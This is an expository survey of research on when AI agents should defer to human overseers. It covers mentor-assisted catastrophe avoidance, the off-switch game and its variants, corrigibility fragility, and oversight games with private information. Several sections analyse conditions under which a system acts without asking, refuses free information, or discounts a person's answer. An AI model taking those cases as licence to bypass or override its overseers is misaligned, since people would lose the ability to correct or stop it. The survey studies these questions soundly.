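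Most tasks include both safe and dangerous steps. An agent preparing the software update can write the code and run the tests by itself, and learn whether the update is sound by doing so. It should ask before the release, because afterwards the team head can no longer prevent the loss of 300.

### Mistakes that end everything

With code changes, the company can absorb an error, and over thousands of changes its average cost comes close to the expected cost. But some errors would put a company out of business. Suppose a company puts the cost of such an error at 10,000 and a review still costs 5, so the threshold is 0.9995. A system that is right 99.96% of the time never requests a review, because its expected loss on each decision is 4, which is less than the cost of a review. After 10,000 decisions, the chance that it has avoided disaster is about 2% (0.9996^10,000).

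The company could put a higher cost on the error, but to do that properly it would have to value everything it would lose, including what later decisions would have brought. It may be easier to limit the total risk. The risk allowed per decision then depends on the number of decisions, which doesn't appear in Chow's rule. To keep the total below 1% over 10,000 decisions, each can carry a risk of about one in a million. Over 100 decisions, each can carry about one in 10,000.

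The usual way of judging a learning system, by whether its error rate falls, has the same weakness. A system that makes 100 errors in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million has cut its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, so it counts as learning well, although any of those errors might have been fatal.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore use a different standard. In each round, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff of an action, m, is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. By catastrophe they mean any harm that nobody can repair, such as a serious medical error or a car crash. Over T rounds, the agent's chance of avoiding one altogether is the product

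m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the *total* regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality one learns only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

In general, if the rate at which an agent asks its mentor for help falls to zero, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments where the mentor would be perfectly safe.

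To see why, suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen by coin toss, is safe. The other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent faces a million inputs and asks the mentor 1,000 times. It therefore never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and it can only guess there because an answer in one section gives no information about the others. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000. An agent that asks more often is just as unlikely to survive if there are more rounds and sections, as long as its questions become rarer and rarer.

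### When an agent can stop asking

The agent fails in that example because the mentor's behaviour has no simple pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve both aims when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. A class is learnable in this sense if, for example, it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs don't cluster too tightly. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of actions. Policies of the form "accept a change if its test score is above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy accepts a change with a low score and rejects one with a higher score. In the coin-toss example, the VC dimension is 10,000, and it increases with the number of sections.

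The proof also assumes local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor would take for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. Formally, if x and x′ are two inputs, using the mentor's action for x′ when the input is x, instead of the one for x, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

The algorithm keeps the number of mistakes small by giving each candidate policy a weight, asking the mentor at random moments, and shifting weight away from policies that disagree with the answers. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also checks before acting for a similar past case in which the mentor took the same action, and asks the mentor if it finds none. A system that checked code changes this way would accept a change without asking only if an engineer had accepted a similar one. It would have to ask about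 an unfamiliar change even when it was confident, which offers some protection against the errors that defeated Shaikh's junior.

An agent that does nothing may be perfectly safe, so we want agents to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that do both, in environments where an action can permanently put some states out of reach. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and an agent that can't ask for help can't tell which is which. Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as a success, because it does as well as anyone can from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who started in the same place and may be in Heaven.

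Under the same kind of conditions and with the same algorithm, the agent's average shortfall in reward and its rate of asking can both provably go to zero. An agent that is guaranteed to be nearly as safe as its mentor, whatever counts as a catastrophe, also ends up in nearly the same situations as the mentor and so earns nearly as much reward.

However, the rate of asking falls very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions over T rounds grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, an agent facing a million rounds would ask in about 3% of them if n = 1, but in 53% if n = 10. With n = 10, it would need 10²² rounds for the rate to fall to 10%. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent data to learn from in advance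 could improve the bounds considerably.

For now, it may be more practical to keep asking, but only about irreversible actions, which were rare in Anthropic's sample of agents' work.

### Relying on the mentor

The theorems assume that the mentor answers every time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that a mentor may not always be available, and the waiting times above suggest that a busy one often won't be. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, a system facing a full queue must answer the question itself. That is tolerable for a code change, but when an action could be catastrophic, the system should hold back until someone is free. *SARC* lists refusing by default among the remedies for an overloaded queue. But holding back isn't always safe. A self-driving car that needs help at high speed can't wait for an answer, so it needs a driver who is ready to take over.

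The mentor must also be safe, because the theorems guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. If a mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 in each round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds is about 37%, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI where no such mentor exists.

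When errors are reversible, a system can learn to allow for an expert's mistakes. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. A system can make good use of these forecasts by learning to subtract the error. On four streams of data, their method had lower losses than seven others that used the experts' answers unchanged. But it relies on seeing the true outcome after every round. An agent that must avoid catastrophe doesn't see how risky its actions were, so it can't learn that its mentor is too bold in the same way.

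The agent also assumes that the mentor's answers accurately reflect what the mentor would do. If a tired engineer approves a dangerous change without reading it, or someone deliberately misleads the agent, the algorithm records the answer as a precedent and may apply it to every similar case without asking again. One bad answer can therefore do more damage than in a system that sends each case to a person separately. Occasionally asking a second engineer the same question would catch some of these errors, but it would require more reviews.

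Finally, the agent has to recognise when a case is unfamiliar. The proofs assume that it measures the distance between cases perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. If an agent mistakes a new kind of case for an old one, it will not ask its mentor for help, however good the mentor is.

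## When the AI system is unsure what its overseer wants

An agent can recognise every unfamiliar case and still not know which outcome its overseer would prefer. Suppose the team head's update is certainly sound this time, but it removes an old feature. Releasing the update is worth 100 to her if she is glad to see the feature go, and −300 if she relies on it. She knows which is true, but the AI system that prepared the update doesn't, and it assigns a probability of 0.8 to her being glad.

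### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses such decisions as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what she values. It moves first, and can take a particular action, do nothing, or propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the robot off.

Let U be the utility of the action to the human, and let doing nothing have a utility of 0. If the robot decides alone, the most it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. A human who makes no mistakes allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so letting her decide yields max(U, 0). The robot's incentive to defer is the difference:

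Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, whatever the human wants. It is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

Δ is a value of information, with her answer as the signal. In the example, Δ is 60, the same as the value of the perfect tester. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to Good's theorem. The reasoning works only because her decision depends on what she wants. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but a strike carries no information about U, so the robot gains nothing by staying exposed to it.

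The original game doesn't include any loss from asking. If asking lowers the payoff by x, the system should defer only when Δ is greater than x. When the system would otherwise release the update, Δ equals 300(1 − p), the expected loss that the head would prevent. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and then 0.99, Δ falls from 60 to 15 and then 3. If x is 10, the system should therefore ask when p is 0.95 but not when p is 0.99.

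The head may also give the wrong answer. If she does so with probability m, regardless of what she wants, deferring is worth 100p(1 − m) − 300(1 − p)m before subtracting the price. The table shows the highest price at which the system would still defer.

| Probability that she is glad | No mistakes | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 | 53 | 46 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 9.5 | 4 | −7 |
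| 0.99 | 3 | −2.1 | −7.2 | −17.4 |

When the figure is negative, the system would act alone even if asking were free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

A fixed error rate may not describe adults well, because they tend to be more careful when more is at stake. In another version of the game, the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 100, the head would block a release she wants 27% of the time, but allow one worth −300 to her only 5% of the time. At p = 0.8, asking her is still worth about 36. At p = 0.95, the system would release without asking, because she would block too many releases she wants.

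For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive splits into two parts:

Δ = σ² · s − |μ| · c

Here s is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with U, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first part is the benefit of her deciding according to what she wants, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second part is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

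A designer can make the system defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but the system will then overvalue its overseer's answers. If the evidence supports a confidence of 0.99 and the designer sets it to 0.8, the system will give up as much as 60 for an answer worth 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful to people when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerating the uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. Calibration therefore matters for a system's beliefs about people's aims as well as for its estimates of its own accuracy.

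### Costly questions and repeated decisions

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine how far the result depends on its assumptions. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, and a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be practically useless. When asking has a downside, the best robot sometimes acts without asking, so it fails the strict test of corrigibility. Freedman and Gleave think people would prefer a robot that asks only when it is really unsure, provided its uncertainty is calibrated.

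Repetition creates a different problem, because a robot that shuts down after its first proposal in a game of 100 rounds loses the other 99. If the human rejects one action but might like another, the robot has a reason to stay on and propose it. Freedman and Gleave solve this problem by giving her a third answer, "wait". If she tells the robot to shut down when she could have said "wait", it can infer that nothing else it might do is worth more to her than shutting down. Even without the third answer, the robots in their examples usually paused or waited for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the rejected action.

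The loss from waiting may also depend on other AI systems. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study whether systems still defer when several of them interact. If each expects the others to act without consulting anyone, waiting for approval can mean losing an advantage. In the example, if a rival's move during the wait for the head's answer would leave her 70 worse off, the system would no longer ask at p = 0.8.

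### Any belief and any pattern of mistakes

The formula with s and c works only for normally distributed beliefs. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about U and any pattern of human mistakes. They show that the system needs only five numbers:

- the probability P₊ that the action is good for the human (with P₋ = 1 − P₊)
- its average gain G when it is good
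- its average loss L when it is bad
- the probability r₊ that she allows a good action
- the probability r₋ that she stops a bad one

With a price x added, deferring is better than acting if

P₋ · r₋ · L > P₊ · (1 − r₊) · G + x.

If the system would otherwise act, deferring to the overseer is worthwhile only when the losses she is expected to prevent exceed the gains she is expected to block plus the cost of deferring. If the system would otherwise do nothing, the gains she is expected to allow must exceed the losses she is expected to let through plus that cost.

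Two kinds of poor overseer give the system different reasons to act alone. An overseer who approves everything prevents no losses and blocks no gains, so the system gains nothing by asking her and will act alone if asking has any cost. An overseer who stops every bad release but also blocks 80% of the good ones prevents an expected loss of 60 and blocks an expected gain of 64, so the system would release the update without asking her even if asking had no cost.

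Wängberg and colleagues treat a human who makes mistakes as someone who sometimes wants the exact opposite of what she really wants, so that both players can be modeled as rational. This is an odd way to describe a person, but it causes no problems when she has only two possible answers, because the wrong answer is then always the opposite of the right one.

### When the human can't compare the options

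In the off-switch game, the human always knows whether she prefers the action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops this assumption and also models how the system learns what she wants. She first sends the system a record of her choices, and it uses them to estimate her utilities. In the paper's example, she has chosen between risottos with different amounts of butter, and the system proposes a new recipe to replace the best one she knows.

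They first suppose that she can always rank the two recipes, though perhaps with mistakes. Their Proposition 4.1 covers four cases:

| | System is certain of her utilities | System is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no mistakes | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She makes mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the uncertainty and the mistakes |

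In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a system that kept only its best estimate of the overseer's utilities never deferred. Three methods that represented the remaining uncertainty, some more roughly than others, led to similar decisions. When Benavoli and colleagues include a penalty for communicating, a system that is certain of the overseer's utilities never defers, even to an overseer who makes no mistakes, because Δ is zero and the penalty is positive.

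The model then lets the human answer that she can't tell the options apart. Suppose the head can't distinguish two designs whose worth to her differs by 20 or less. If the system asks her about such a pair, she names both. Deferring then has two possible payoffs, each equal to the worth of one design minus a penalty ε for the imprecise answer. The penalty is above 0 and at most 20, the largest difference she can't detect.

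If the system is certain that a new design is worth 15 more to its overseer than the old one, releasing it brings 15. Asking her brings less, either 15 − ε or −ε. Proposition 4.2 generalises this to any system that is certain what the options are worth to her. Such a system shouldn't ask about options she can't tell apart, but it loses nothing by asking when the difference exceeds the limit below which she can't tell them apart.

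An uncertain system has a harder decision. Suppose it thinks the new design is worth 15 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. Releasing it has an expected value of 3.5. If the system asks, the head will certainly stop the bad design, but with probability 0.9 she can't choose. With ε = 10, deferring is worth between 0.9 × (−10) = −9 and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Benavoli and colleagues give two criteria. The cautious one requires the lower figure to be at least as good as both acting and doing nothing, so the system doesn't defer. The permissive one requires this only of the higher figure, so the system defers. If ε were 12, the higher figure would be 2.7 and the system wouldn't defer under either criterion.

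The penalty therefore applies to deferral only when the human can't give a precise answer. Benavoli and colleagues adapt it from a method for scoring classifiers that may name several categories. The model doesn't determine the penalty's size, so a company would have to justify a figure, perhaps based on the time an inconclusive review wastes.

### Several aims at once

People may also be unable to compare options because they have several aims. Suppose the head wants software that is both fast and simple, but has no fixed rate for trading speed against simplicity. Benavoli and colleagues give each aim its own utility and count one option as better than another only if it is better on every aim. This resembles Bewley's unanimity rule, with aims in place of probabilities.

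Under their Proposition 5.1, no alternative beats deferring to a human who makes no mistakes. If she does make mistakes, some alternative always beats deferring when the system is certain of her utilities. When the system is uncertain of them, whether any alternative beats deferring depends on the case.

"No alternative beats deferring" is a weaker claim than it seems. Suppose a new design adds 50 in speed and is equally likely to add 20 in simplicity or take away 30. The head allows the design only if it improves both speed and simplicity.

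| | Speed | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Release without asking | 50 | −5 |
| Let her decide | 25 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Letting the overseer decide is better than doing nothing, but between letting her decide and releasing the design, neither option is better on both aims. So far, the system may either ask her or release the design without asking, and which it does depends on the default its designer chose.

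A designer could avoid these gaps by making people choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows how forced choices can then look like mistakes in the data. Suppose the new design is certain to add 50 in speed and take away 30 in simplicity. If the head has to choose, she might give speed a weight w and simplicity a weight 1 − w, and prefer the new design when w is above 0.375. If her weight is 0.40 on Monday and 0.35 on Tuesday, she reverses her choice without having made a mistake, but in the system's data it looks like one. This fits the headset experiments, in which indecisive people contradicted themselves more often when they had to choose.

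Developers usually train language models on comparisons in which a person has to prefer one of two answers. By Proposition 4.1, a system trained this way would never defer to her if it were certain of her utilities. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that two answers are incomparable. That would give the system better data and is one way to preserve deference. Even without that option, a system that stays uncertain about a person's aims may still defer to her when she seems to make mistakes.

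### A system that refuses free information

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) raises two objections to the claim that uncertainty makes AI systems defer. The first is that a system may not value learning. Good's theorem covers only systems that are certain to update their probabilities correctly, and exact updating is in general too demanding for computers, so real systems will only approximate it. An advanced system would presumably know this about itself, and Neth argues that any doubt about its own updating can make it rational for the system to refuse free information.

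Systems that use sets of probabilities can also refuse free information, as in Bradley and Steele's marble example. Suppose a survey found that exactly 80% of users are glad to lose the old feature, and the system treats the head as a typical user. Half of all users prefer the keyboard and half the mouse, but the survey didn't record each user's preference. The unhappy 20% could all prefer the keyboard, all prefer the mouse, or be a mix. The system can ask the head, at no cost, which she prefers.

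Before the system asks, the probability that she is glad is 0.8, and releasing the update is worth 20. If she answers either "keyboard" or "mouse", the probability could be anything from 0.6 to 1, so a release could be worth anything from −60 to 100. A system that follows the worst-case rule would hold the update back after either answer, so it would give up as much as 20 to avoid hearing one.

Yet the same system would let her make the decision if it were sure that she makes no mistakes. Her decision would then yield max(U, 0), which is at least as good as releasing or holding back in every state, so it is also at least as good under every probability in the set. The objection therefore applies more to asking a person about her aims than to handing her the decision. Neth notes a similar distinction between a system that automatically carries out her answer and one that hears it and then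 decides.

It applies to both if the system doesn't know how reliable she is. Suppose the system is sure of the 0.8 but thinks she could be wrong anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time. In the worst case, letting her decide is worth 80 − 140 × 0.5 = 10. Releasing the update is worth 20, so a system that chooses the option with the best worst case releases it.

Designers have several possible replies. They could choose Bradley and Steele's permissive rule, which never requires an agent to refuse free evidence. They could build a system that sticks to its plans. If it had committed to releasing the update whatever she said about keyboards, it would have lost nothing by hearing her answer. Benavoli and colleagues separate imprecise probabilities from incomplete preferences. Their system uses a single probability distribution to learn the aims of someone who can't compare every option, so a designer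 can respect incomparable aims without using sets of probabilities. The bluntest reply, which Neth considers, is not to build systems that are averse to risk or ambiguity. He thinks this would be a real drawback, because many people are averse to both and may want their AI systems to be too.

### When the answer doesn't reveal what she wants

Neth's second objection applies even to an ideal expected-utility maximiser. In an example he adapts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice decides and makes no mistakes, she accepts with probability 0.9 and gains 45 on average when she does, so deferring is worth 40.5.

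Now suppose her answer misrepresents her wishes with probability m. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, perhaps even to herself. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41m, and Rob books without asking if m is above about 1.2%. In Russell's original version, where the booking is worth between −40 and 60, Rob is much less sure, so he defers unless m is above about 31%.

Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.7, while hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. Good's theorem is about learning before choosing, so it gives Rob a reason to hear her answer but not to obey it, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

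Rob may be right to book without asking if his beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the game was meant to keep people in control when designers can't specify human aims correctly, and it depends on designers giving the system sensible beliefs about those aims. In Russell's more alarming example, a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A system that is confident people won't mind, and slightly doubts their answers, might go ahead without asking.

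Carey (2017) had already argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that systems should follow shutdown commands even if their beliefs or their model of human aims contain errors, perhaps by relying on one small, carefully checked component. More learning doesn't necessarily help, because a system that has become certain its owner loves vanilla ice cream will treat a request for chocolate as a mistake.

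Neth argues that people misreport their wishes too often for us to assume such failures will be rare, and that a single failure could do permanent damage. This seems right for irreversible actions. For a hotel booking that Alice can cancel, a 1% failure rate may be acceptable if it means fewer questions.

Another reply is to stop relying on the system's uncertainty to make it follow the most important instructions. Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility, under which the system first compares options by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction and uses task performance only to break ties. No gain on the task can then outweigh compliance. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly keeps five goals separate and ranks a limited task reward below the other four, which include deference, truthfulness and low impact.

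Strict priority works better for a shutdown rule than for most other rules. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, an absolute ban on killing might stop a robot from ever driving, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. An instruction to shut down is clear, and engineers can prepare for what follows, as they do when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But a system that defers must decide when to ask as well as obey instructions, and if asking also had strict priority, it would ask about every mug and plate, however burdensome the questions were.

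### When the system knows things the human doesn't

So far, the human has known everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side some private information. In their example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that works on one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

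| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 should agree, which gives an average payoff of 1 overall. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. So the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational, wants the same thing and can answer at no cost.

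Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the system knows, and that never deferring is optimal in the reverse case. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the system defer *less*. In a second example, the operating system has three equally likely versions, and the code is of type A or B:

| | Type A | Type B |
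|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always ask, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, for an average of 4/3. She then knows that any code she is asked about is type B, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on 1.1. If the assistant always asked, she would have to agree on 1.1 without knowing the type, and the average would be 7/6.

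Letting the assistant send a short message can also make it defer less. But if it can tell her everything it knows, always deferring is optimal again. In the first example, she would then agree only when the code matches her computer, for an average payoff of 2. These results assume that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. If each question reduces it by x, always asking with a full explanation yields an average of 2 − x, while asking only about code for version 2.0 yields 1.75 − x/2. Always asking is therefore better only if x is below 0.5.

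The assistant's independence does not make the person worse off if the payoffs capture everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may leave something out, and a system that avoids shutdown to maximise them may then act against her wishes.

### When asking and overseeing both cost something

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds costs to a game in which the AI system and its overseer each know something the other doesn't. For example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. It can sense whether the shelf is sound, and the operator knows how much she values speed and safety. The retrieval is worth 430 to her on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She can stop the retrieval only if the robot asks, and asking costs 100.

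The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is damaged, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If she doesn't treat a question from the robot as a warning, she will let it go ahead even when it asks. The robot has detected the damage but expects her to approve anyway, so asking would waste 100. It fetches the item without asking, and the load will probably fall.

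If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage, the question itself tells her to stop the retrieval. The robot is still unsure of her aims, since some operators would want the item even from a damaged shelf. Let b be the probability that she isn't one of them. Asking is worthwhile if b is above

b* = cost of asking / (840 − cost of overseeing).

If overseeing has no cost, b* is 100/840, or about 0.12. The robot in the example puts b at 0.5, so it should ask. Before the robot inspects the shelf, the agreement is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

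An operator who ignores the warning in the question steps in only if her own probability of damage is above

q* = (430 + cost of overseeing) / (430 + 840),

which is about 0.34 when overseeing is free. The avoidable harm occurs when b is above b* but her probability of damage is no higher than q*. If overseeing cost 140, b* would rise only to 0.14, but q* would rise to 0.45. The cost would therefore hardly affect a team that understands the signal, but an operator who ignores it would overlook many more dangers.

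The operator may learn over time. Nine in ten retrievals from a damaged shelf end with a falling load or a dropped item, so she would soon become suspicious, but only after an accident. The robot could also ask about damage even if it expects her to ignore the first question, so that she treats the next one as a warning. Tong shows that always asking about damage is better than never asking if b is above b*/γ, where γ is the weight on the next round relative to the present one. With γ = 0.9, this threshold is about 0.13. The best way to combine the two kinds of learning is still unknown.

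A question from the robot serves as a warning only if the robot doesn't ask when the shelf is sound. If it asked before every retrieval, the operator would learn nothing from the question and would have to rely on her own estimate of 30%.
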